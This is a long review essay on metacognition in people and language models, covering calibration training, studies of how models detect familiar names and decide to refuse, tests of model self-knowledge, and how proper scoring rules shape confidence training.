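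A much larger study points to the same conclusion. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, gave about half of 518 people feedback after every trial of a perceptual task. The feedback reduced bias but made people no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The study didn't directly test Carpenter's method, because the feedback was about the task and didn't score people's confidence.

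Pooled results are more favourable but harder to interpret. *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues) combined 46 articles on many kinds of training, including mindfulness and classroom teaching. On average, training improved metacognition by a little over half a standard deviation. But 60 of the 83 results came from questionnaires or interviews about how people think, which don't measure whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. Only five studies measured efficiency, with an average gain of 0.62 standard deviations and an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.07. The average gain in discrimination was 0.33 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Zhai and colleagues also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Their analysis didn't report effects on untrained tasks separately, so it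 provides little evidence about transfer.

### Is there one general ability?

Transfer would be more plausible if people used a single ability to judge their answers on every task. If they did, people who are good at this on one task should be good at it on others. Most early studies found no such link for discrimination, but they were small, with 23 to 52 participants.

*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) tested 181 young adults on four tasks: remembering pairs of words, answering general-knowledge questions, judging which of two circles held more dots, and working with short strings of letters and numbers. In each task, people chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. Those who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the others. The study also compared people's metacognitive efficiency, which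 is how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, given how well they did the task. Five of the six correlations in efficiency between tasks were statistically significant, including some between tasks on which performance was unrelated.

This is the best evidence for a general ability, but such an ability may account for only a modest part of the differences between people. Mazancieux and colleagues chose their sample size expecting a correlation of about 0.4. Even that would mean that differences in efficiency on one task account for only 16% of the differences on another. Each task had just 40 trials, which left each person's efficiency uncertain, so a statistical model had to estimate the correlations by pooling information across the group. The researchers had also planned to base their analysis on AUROC, but changed it because AUROC partly reflects how well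 people do the task. The reason was sensible, but the change makes the result a somewhat less independent test.

Other studies have found a narrower ability. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, describe an earlier experiment by Gilbert with two perceptual tasks and a memory task. People who were good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on one perceptual task tended to be good at it on the other, but this skill didn't predict any of the measures on the memory task. Their average confidence, however, was related across all three tasks. Sachdeva and Gilbert say most studies also find that the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is specific to the type of task.

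Even the link in average confidence may partly reflect real ability, since a person who is confident about everything may be good at many things. In Sachdeva and Gilbert's own experiment with 138 people, those who were less confident on the perceptual tasks set more reminders instead of relying on memory, but they were no more likely to set reminders when they would have done better without them. Sachdeva and Gilbert attribute this to real differences in ability, which remained even though the perceptual tasks adjusted their difficulty to keep everyone at about 70% accuracy.

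These correlations don't show what training would do. People could have a general ability to judge their confidence that practice doesn't improve. They could also lack such an ability but still learn a habit that helps on every task, such as looking for reasons against their answer.

### What forecasters have that others lack

Weather forecasters are the usual example of how well people can judge their confidence when conditions are good. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They make many similar forecasts, and within a day or so they find out whether it rained, which is hard to dispute.

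Political experts have usually had little practice in stating probabilities, and have seldom got prompt, clear feedback on whether they were right. In research that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, experts forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than people forecasting outside theirs. Forecasting tournaments provide some of the missing practice and feedback, because people predict real events and receive scores when the outcomes are known. Tournaments also avoid some weaknesses of laboratory training. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises earlier training studies for relying on students with little reason to care about the task, and on one-off sessions that couldn't show whether any improvement lasted.

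*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a mathematical reason why feedback matters so much. People who learn each outcome before making their next judgment can always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they can generally expect this only if they regard the events as independent.

Suppose someone taking a 100-question quiz thinks it is equally likely to be an ordinary one, on which they would get 90% right, or one full of trick questions, on which they would get 60% right. They can reasonably give each answer 75% confidence. But they will get either about 90 or about 60 answers right, so their calibration will be poor either way. If they see the result after each question, they will soon work out which kind of quiz it is and can adjust.

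This suggests that forecasters' calibration depends partly on a steady supply of results, which they would lose for a while if they moved to another field. Similarly, *Takeaways from calibration training* describes how one person felt less well calibrated after switching to a new category of questions, and needed some practice and feedback to catch up. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced", although Lichtenstein had herself run the 1980 training.

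### From quick answers to long reasoning

Carpenter's memory task had a very different subject from the brightness task, but the two were otherwise much alike. In both, people chose between two images, so a guess was right half the time. The analysis excluded answers that took more than two seconds. The program held accuracy at about 75% on most versions, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to trained confidence when questions get harder.

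Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's general-knowledge questions were much closer to attribute lookups. But neither they nor Carpenter and colleagues trained people on simple recall and then tested them on a long reasoning task. Of the tasks described here, the closest to working something out was in the study by Mazancieux and colleagues, which involved no training. People saw a string such as 7A5N2 for one second, added up the numbers and remembered the letters.

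Learning to say 65% sure instead of 80% sure about quiz answers gives people no practice at combining doubts about the many steps of a long argument. In the experiments by Carpenter, Rouy and Mazancieux and their colleagues, researchers also had an answer key for every trial, but someone who has spent a week on a proof may have nothing to check it against.

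## What do language models go by when they say that they know?

A language model could judge whether it knows an answer in either of the ways psychologists have proposed for people. It might have some direct sign that the answer is stored, or it might go by cues such as a familiar name. One advantage of studying models rather than people is that researchers can record a model's internal activity as it reads a question, change that activity, and see whether the reply changes too.

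### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether a model knew them. They asked two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 model for several facts about each one, such as when a player was born. A player or film counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers dropped the rest.

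They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They chose only features that scored well on all four kinds of name. One chosen feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

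To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them, a method known as steering. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also refuse to answer about a famous player. Removing that feature's influence made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

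Ferrando and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. The unknown-name feature weakens the parts of the model that normally fetch facts about whatever the question names. They had found the features in a version of Gemma not yet trained as a chatbot, so they think the chatbot training made use of a signal that was already there.

They warn that this kind of awareness may be specific to recalling facts, and need not imply any other form of self-knowledge. Even for recalling facts, the features are limited, because they were chosen for separating known names from unknown ones, and a model can recognise a player but still get the birthplace wrong. However, they also found other features, apparently related to uncertainty, that helped to predict wrong answers.

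### Familiar names and missing facts

Later work measured how much recognising a name can differ from knowing the facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. It used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Before the model began its answer, the probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. A probe trained on one kind of name also worked on the others, with an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

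Recognition of names carried over well from athletes to musicians, but it is only one part of knowing an answer. The smallest model's probe did as well as any, yet the model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five of its attempts. The larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 of them. The marking was strict and penalised some answers only because they had been cut short, but under a more lenient standard the count still rose with model size, from 6 to 33. It was also much harder to tell from the models' internal activity which answers about the famous athletes would be right.

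Familiarity is still a useful cue, because models tend to know more about names that appeared more often in their training data. Brzezinka (2026) tested this in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* with 1,200 real Polish names, grouped by how often people view their Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented ones. The largest Bielik model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least viewed tenth of the names and 68% of the time for the most viewed tenth. Its internal familiarity score also rose with page views (average correlation 0.57). In two model families without special training in Polish, the correlation was never above 0.11, although probes could tell real names from invented ones.

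The same study repeated the steering experiment on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the model's activity towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Brzezinka applied the push throughout each answer, so the result shows that familiarity can control refusal but doesn't show that it normally does.

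Whether a model refuses also depends on how its developers trained it to behave. The largest models in the other three families never refused in 1,600 answers each, even though their internal activity distinguished real names from invented ones fairly well. When asked about real people, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 52% to 64% of the time, depending on their profession, but it declined only 3% of the time when asked about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a general caution about biographies, in addition to any internal signal of what the model knows.

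Another cue for refusal is the date. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B a set of 784 questions, some about events after its training data ended. It refused 147, all about these later events. Nearly every question about the later events named a year. The model refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong.

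Kazei's steering results also suggest caution about what refusal experiments reveal, because steering seems to change how a reply starts and not what the model knows, at least in the model he tested. He could make the model begin a refusal on most of the questions it had been getting wrong, but only about a third of these openings turned into real refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its internal activity, worked equally well. Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the right answers intact.

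### Changing the cues and leaving the question alone

A simpler test is to add some text before a question and see whether the model becomes more or less sure that it knows the answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* with Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained to predict whether it could answer trivia questions correctly. They asked it for a yes or no before it answered, and calculated its stated chance of knowing by dividing the probability it gave to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

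They put short pieces of text in front of 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer. The last column below is the stated chance minus the accuracy, so a positive figure means overconfidence.

| Text before the question | Stated chance of knowing | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 | +0.191 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 | −0.240 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 | +0.196 |
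| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 0.436 | −0.138 |
| Related sentences, true | 0.677 | 0.510 | +0.167 |
| Related sentences, false | 0.772 | 0.397 | +0.375 |

A few irrelevant words made an overconfident model very underconfident, while its accuracy rose slightly. False sentences on the right subject produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy. The presence of extra text alone can't explain this, because related and unrelated words came in the same format and the stated chance differed by 0.49 between them. The model may have treated the text as material it was supposed to use and answered "no" when the material didn't help, but even then its answer would be a poor guide to whether it knew.

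Fu and colleagues also looked at the 1,149 questions, out of 5,000, for which all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. A model with good self-knowledge would give its answers to all of these a low chance of being right. This model gave an average chance of 0.41 where its wrong answers varied most, and 0.81 on the 31 questions where it gave the same wrong answer more than about 80% of the time.

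The overall correlation between consistency and confidence was modest, at 0.24, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of those 31 questions. Still, the result suggests that a model can be highly confident in a plausible wrong answer if it produces that answer reliably. Koriat's students showed no such effect in their quick ratings, but he compared answers across a group of people, while Fu and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model.

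Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the same tests on the model before they trained it to judge its knowledge. This is an important gap, because the training may have made the model sensitive to these cues, or the model may have been sensitive already.

In another of their experiments, which doesn't depend on that training, they taught seven models new facts but nothing about judging their own knowledge. All seven became more accurate, but in six the yes-or-no judgment became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. In one, accuracy rose by 12 points while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to guessing. If the judgment came from checking memory directly, it should have kept up with the new facts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training a model only to give answers may also damage its ability to respond sensibly to a yes-or-no question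 about itself.

Kim and Kang (2026) report in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that a model's stated confidence in an answer it is given also depends on how that answer is worded.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A model's confidence can be accurate without reflecting any self-knowledge. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) points out that some questions are hard for every model, so a prediction can match a model's accuracy without drawing on anything specific to that model. For example, low confidence on every question about 1930s goalkeepers will usually match a model's own accuracy, but it would match other models' accuracy just as well.

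Moran and Whiting (2026) tested for this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, using 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They used six sets of questions covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before a model attempted a question, they asked it whether it could answer, yes or no. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they removed the passage and asked whether the model could answer without it.

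On the factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. On SQuAD, a single shared scale of apparent difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence. The scale's correlation with how hard the questions actually were for the models as a group was 0.59, but it fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting left out the questions on which nearly all the models agreed. The scale was therefore mostly useful for identifying very easy and very hard questions.

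Their main test compares two models at a time. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate overall, and there are 100 questions that A says it can answer and B says it can't. On 40 of these, only one of the two models answers correctly. If each model's claims reflect its own strengths, A should be right on most of the 40, perhaps 30. If the claims reflect only how hard a question looks, and A says yes more readily, each model should be right on about 20.

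Moran and Whiting turned this into a score from −1 to 1, where zero means that differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even these small scores may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model that answers no to everything and gets everything wrong would do well on this test against any better model, without any knowledge about individual questions. When they compared only models with similar accuracy, the link between confidence and performance disappeared on five of the six sets.

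The exception was MathBench, a set of mathematics problems. Moran and Whiting found that models trained to reason at length often solved these problems while deciding whether they could. Most of the effect came from pairs in which only one model had this training. When both had it, there was no significant link. An overseer may still find such confidence useful, but it comes from solving the problem rather than from knowing in advance whether the model can solve it.

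The average of all the models' answers often predicted a model's performance better than its own answers did. Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku about each SQuAD question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence, which predicted its performance with an AUROC of 0.622. The average of all the models' answers predicted it with an AUROC of 0.750. For GPT-4o, the figures were closer, at 0.731 and 0.751.

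The study's main weakness is that its pairwise test used a single yes or no. A model may answer yes whether it is 55% or 95% sure, so the test could hide small differences in self-knowledge. But *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result from a test without this restriction. Two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, learned to predict from a question alone whether each of them would get it right. They were about as good at predicting each other's results as their own.

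### A small private signal for facts

Models might have private information about themselves that these comparisons can't detect. Two models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so anything that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's too. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models had the same outcome on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

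Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's own internal activity or another model's. Over all the questions, using the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5%, which appeared for all three models on all three sets of questions. On mathematics, it still gave no advantage.

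This is the best evidence here for privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an equally informed outsider lacks. But the advantage was small and appeared only on the questions where all the probes did worst. It also may not transfer well to other kinds of questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the private signal comes from the process of retrieving a fact. If so, a model that learned to report that signal on questions about birthplaces would have no matching signal to report on a proof.

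Models also differ in how well their internal activity predicts whether they will answer correctly. Kazei compared predictions that used this activity with predictions based only on features of the question, such as its wording, subject and expected difficulty. On his own 784 questions, internal activity improved the predictions for Qwen3-1.7B by at most about 3 percentage points. On two standard sets of trivia questions, it improved the predictions for Llama 3.2 3B by 21 to 25 points, 5.7 times the improvement for Qwen3-1.7B on one set and 2.2 times on the other. A probe trained to predict correctness from Llama's internal activity on one set of factual questions kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when it was tested on another set.

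Kazei notes that the Llama 3 models had been trained to refuse questions they tended to get confidently wrong, and that the published reports on the other models describe no similar training. This training may have strengthened the signal, but the comparison can't show that it did, because it includes only a few models, which differ in many other ways. All the question sets also tested recall.

### What changes once there is an answer

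Most of the evidence so far concerns confidence before answering. The case for an internal signal of correctness is stronger after the model has produced an answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where stated confidence comes from in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered a trivia question and was then prompted to rate its confidence.

They found that the rating depended heavily on the model's activity at the line break just after the answer. When they replaced this activity with activity from a question on which the model had been less confident, its confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. They also blocked the model's access to particular parts of the text when it gave its rating. Blocking the line break changed about 21% of ratings, while blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking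 an irrelevant position did. The model appears to form a judgment as it finishes answering, store it, and later read it out.

The stored judgment reflects more than the probability the model gave its own words. Six measures of word probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. This counts against the idea that stated confidence is only a reaction to surface cues in the request for a rating. Stated confidence was still worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average probability of the words in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

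*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a later study by the same lead author, suggests what else stated confidence might reflect. Models answered a question, rated their confidence and, in a separate step, decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the probability of the answer, the remainder still predicted the decision but was close to useless for predicting correctness. Stated confidence may therefore partly measure how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

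Kumaran also found that answer probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. This may not be true in general. Kim and Kang kept the answers and the stated confidence fixed and changed only the surrounding text in which they measured the answer's probability. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which of the two measures had the better AUROC.

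Neither of Kumaran's studies rules out the possibility that models mainly detect difficult questions. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, addressed this by holding difficulty constant. They gave models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. Among pictures of equal difficulty, the model was more likely to be right when its preference was stronger. As the pictures became easier, its preference grew stronger when it was right but weaker when it was wrong. This pattern would be expected if the strength of the preference reflected the evidence for the chosen answer.

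The same pattern appeared in a simple memory task, but only part of it held in complex visual reasoning. The strength of the preference still helped to predict correctness there, even after accounting for difficulty, but the contrast between right and wrong answers no longer had the expected shape. A signal that works as expected on simple choices may therefore work differently on the problems where an overseer most needs it.

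*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a related split. Once question difficulty was known, a model's internal activity early in its reasoning, before it had settled on an answer, did little to improve predictions of which questions it would get right. But the activity could help to distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same question. So a model may carry useful information about how an attempt is going even if it has little special knowledge of which questions it can solve.

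### How far the parallel with people goes

Models make some of the same mistakes as the people in Koriat's and Metcalfe's experiments. Familiar names and related material can raise their confidence when they don't have the answer, and a wrong answer that comes readily can seem as good as a right one. Models and people may also both assess familiarity before they finish searching for an answer. The unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 weakens the search for facts about a name, much as people in Koriat and Levy-Sadot's model give up early on a question that seems unfamiliar. Familiarity is usually a good guide for both, since they tend to know more about names they have encountered often.

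The parallel is weaker for private information. People in Nelson and Narens's study predicted their own recognition better than observers did, but models' stated confidence shows almost no such advantage. The comparison isn't quite fair to models, because the human observers had only a face and a response time to go on, while a model predicting another model's results can read the question and may have learned from much of the same text. A closer human test would compare people's predictions of their own results with predictions made by someone with a very similar education.

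It is also hard to equate a model's refusal with a weak feeling of knowing. The Bielik models almost never refused, however unfamiliar the name, and Gemma-4-12B often refused questions about real people but seldom about cities. Developers can train a model to refuse more or less often, possibly without changing what it can detect about its own knowledge.

Fu and colleagues call their model's yes-or-no judgment a "functional feeling of knowing" because it can do a similar job to the human feeling, such as deciding when to answer and when to look something up. They don't claim that the model feels anything or that it reaches its judgment as people do. They trained the model to make this judgment using data on which of its answers were right, so it could resemble human judgments because the model learned similar cues in a very different way.

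## How is a model trained to report what it knows, and what does the training leave open?

Fu and colleagues' model learned to judge its own knowledge from a record of which of its answers were right. Most training of this kind starts from such a record, which researchers use in two main ways. In supervised training, they work out the confidence the model should have stated and train it to state that figure. In reinforcement learning, they let the model choose a figure and score it according to whether the answer was right.

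### Learning from measured success rates

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used a simple version of the supervised recipe to train two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

1. The model answers each problem ten times, with some randomness so that its answers can differ.
2. A program compares the ten answers with the answer key.
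3. The share of right answers becomes the target confidence for that problem, so seven right out of ten gives a target of 70.
4. Further training, known as fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to write "70" when it has answered that problem and has to state its confidence.

Jang and colleagues trained the models only on the confidence figure, not on the reasoning or the answer. On new problems from the same set, one model's ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81.

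The target is only an estimate of the model's real success rate. If that rate is 70% on a problem, the share of right answers will typically be off by about 14 points with ten attempts and by 6 or 7 points with fifty.

The target also depends only on the problem, so a wrong answer gets the same target as a right one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, avoid this by setting each answer's target halfway between the success rate on the problem and the answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the success rate is 70%, right answers get a target of 85% and wrong ones 35%. The average target is still 70%, but examining the particular answer it gave now helps the model match its target.

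A fall in ECE doesn't show that a model has learned anything about individual questions. Jang and colleagues also trained a model on random targets, which were unrelated to how well it did on each problem. Its ECE was about 0.05 worse than with the real targets, which puts it at about 0.11, roughly half the untrained model's 0.21. The model had probably just learned to state lower confidence.

### Rewarding the right figure

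In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets y to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is −(q − y)², the negative of the Brier score. At 90% confidence, the reward is −0.01 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. Training then makes replies that received higher rewards more likely.

Under this reward, a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Call that chance p. The answer is right with probability p, and the penalty is then (1 − q)². It is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the penalty is then q². The average penalty is

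p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, the confidence the model states. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is q = p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% or 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores don't have it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get an average penalty of 0.42 by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%, so the training would encourage overconfidence.

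*ConfTuner* (2025) uses squared error in supervised training too. It compares the probabilities the model gives each possible confidence figure with whether the answer was right, so it doesn't need a success rate from repeated attempts.

The squared-error reward gives the model no reason to answer well, since it could avoid every penalty by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding one point for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

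Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They compared it with one they had rewarded only for right answers. Their model was about as accurate (62% against 63%), but its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50.

Even with a good reward, training may not teach a model to report its confidence as well as it could. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies before this training. Such a model has few chances to learn that 30% would earn a better reward on a hard question. When the researchers trained one of these models with Damani's reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise.

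They therefore used the supervised recipe first, so that the model started out using the whole scale. On eight sets of maths problems, the reward alone gave an average ECE of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.82. With supervised training first, these improved to 0.09 and 0.86. The untrained model's AUROC on the same problems was 0.72, so the reward alone improved discrimination in the final test, even though the training curve had shown no gain.

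### Two models that look the same in training

The derivation leaves open where the model's estimate of p comes from. Damani and colleagues point out that once an answer exists, it is right or wrong, so its objective chance of being right is 1 or 0. Any figure in between reflects the limited information or computation available to the model. If the model can tell only whether a name is familiar, its best report for every familiar name is the share of familiar-name questions it gets right.

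Suppose a model trains on 1,000 lookup questions, half about familiar names and half about unfamiliar ones. It gets 90% of the familiar half right and 10% of the unfamiliar half. It learns to state a confidence of 0.9 for familiar names and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones.

The model's ECE is zero because both of its confidence figures exactly match how often it is right. Across the 250,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it gives the right answer higher confidence in 202,500 and both answers equal confidence in 45,000. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.90.

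The model then gets multi-step questions about the same names, such as which of two players was born closer to the capital of the country where he won his first trophy. It gets 40% of them right, but it states 0.9 every time because the names are still familiar. Its ECE is now 0.5, and its AUROC is also 0.5 because its right and wrong answers all have the same stated confidence. Its average squared error is 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 it would have had by always stating 0.5.

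A second model might track its own chance of success. On the lookups, that chance is 90% for each familiar name and 10% for each unfamiliar one, so the two models give identical reports and earn identical rewards. If its chance of success is 70% on half of the multi-step questions and 10% on the other half, the second model reports those figures.

| | Lookups used in training | Multi-step questions about familiar names |
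|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 50% | 40% |
| Model that goes by the name | ECE 0, AUROC 0.90 | ECE 0.5, AUROC 0.5 |
| Model that tracks its chance of success | ECE 0, AUROC 0.90 | ECE 0, AUROC 0.81 |

Testing these two models on more lookups of the same kind could not tell them apart. Both fit the training data, and which one training produces depends on what is easiest to learn. Familiarity is an obvious candidate, since models already have internal features that respond to known names.

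In general, confidence inferred from a cue stays calibrated only while the cue predicts success at the same rate. The mix of questions can change without affecting calibration. If 900 rather than 500 of the 1,000 lookups were about familiar names, the first model's ECE would still be zero, although its AUROC would fall to 0.74. The model would become miscalibrated if its answers about familiar names were no longer right 90% of the time.

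Existing models show something like this pattern without special training. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence correlated only weakly (0.13) with whether the model knew the particular fact.

### Can varied training data remove the shortcut?

One reply is that the training data in this example were too narrow. Suppose the researchers add 500 of the multi-step questions, and the model now gets 65% of the familiar-name questions right overall. If it still goes only by the name, it can do no better than state 0.65 for all of them, with an average squared error of about 0.23. If it can state 0.4 for the multi-step questions and 0.9 for the others, the error falls to about 0.17, so training now rewards using more than the name.

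This is a good reason to vary the training data, but variation doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to track its own chance of success. It could instead learn a second cue, such as the number of steps in the question. It would then be calibrated on both kinds of training question but could fail on a third kind, such as one-step questions about familiar names that contain a false assumption. Adding new data removes only the shortcuts that fail on that data.

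A more demanding kind of variety keeps the question the same and changes what the model knows. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) used versions of the same model saved at different points in its original training. They picked questions that one version got right and another got wrong. A confidence score based only on the question would be the same for both versions, so it couldn't show which one was right.

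The researchers compared two methods on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One used the probability of the model's most likely answer. The other used confidence training on the same saved versions of the model that the researchers later tested, but with different questions. The two methods were almost equal on the full set, with AUROCs of 0.886 and 0.890. On the questions where the versions differed, they scored 0.760 and 0.825, a difference that the ordinary test on the full set had hidden.

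Training one confidence reporter on several versions at once improved its results on these questions, which supports training on varied data. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues also found that reporters with equal scores on one version could behave very differently on others. But their test doesn't rule out every shortcut. When only one of two versions is right, their answers differ, so a reporter could do well by noticing that one answer is implausible, without detecting what the model knows.

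### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn from this kind of training. They trained ten fairly small models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without writing out their reasoning. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the right option, and the training penalised the squared error of that prediction. A probe on the model's internal activity produced the prediction, and the training adjusted both the probe and the model.

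The researchers kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training and tested the models on those. They chose them so that the models would be about as accurate on the held-out topics as on the training topics. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty might have explained the results.

On these held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73 after training, up from 0.04. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the untrained models had to state their confidence in words. Yax and colleagues were more interested in whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or output consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, even a wrong one. If a model puts 95% on a wrong option out of four and splits the rest evenly, its accuracy on that question is under 0.02, but its consistency is 0.82.

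After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on medical questions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Most of the other models showed a similar split, with confidence closer to consistency on science and medicine and closer to accuracy on arithmetic.

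Yax and colleagues think the reason is how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on harder multiplication and easy addition. No training topics were that similar to philosophy or ophthalmology. Two other results support this explanation. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence went back to following consistency. And across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

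Confidence began to follow consistency early in training, but on science and medicine it began to follow accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. By then the models had in effect learned their own results on those questions, much as an outsider could learn them.

The probe sat at the end of the network, where it could read off the probabilities of the answer options, so Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55, and the special link with accuracy in arithmetic mostly disappeared, but confidence still followed consistency.

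Consistency is a more useful cue to correctness than a familiar name, because a model can be consistent on any subject and its consistency reflects its own answers. But a consistent answer can still be wrong. If a model can't tell its firm true beliefs from its firm false ones, and 80% of its firm answers are right, the squared-error reward is highest on average when it states about 80% confidence in all of them. That figure will be too high on a subject where only 40% of its firm answers are right. Koriat's students had a similar problem with deceptive questions, where the answer that came readily was usually wrong.

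The study doesn't prove that the models base their confidence on their own consistency. Some other property, such as the familiarity of the subject, might make a model both more consistent and more confident. The experiments also didn't include questions that require written reasoning.

### Training a model to say whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to rule out several shortcuts. They asked the model each question from TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, in two separate conversations. The model had to answer the question in one and say yes or no in the other when asked whether it knew the answer. It earned one point for a right answer and one point if its yes or no matched whether it had answered correctly.

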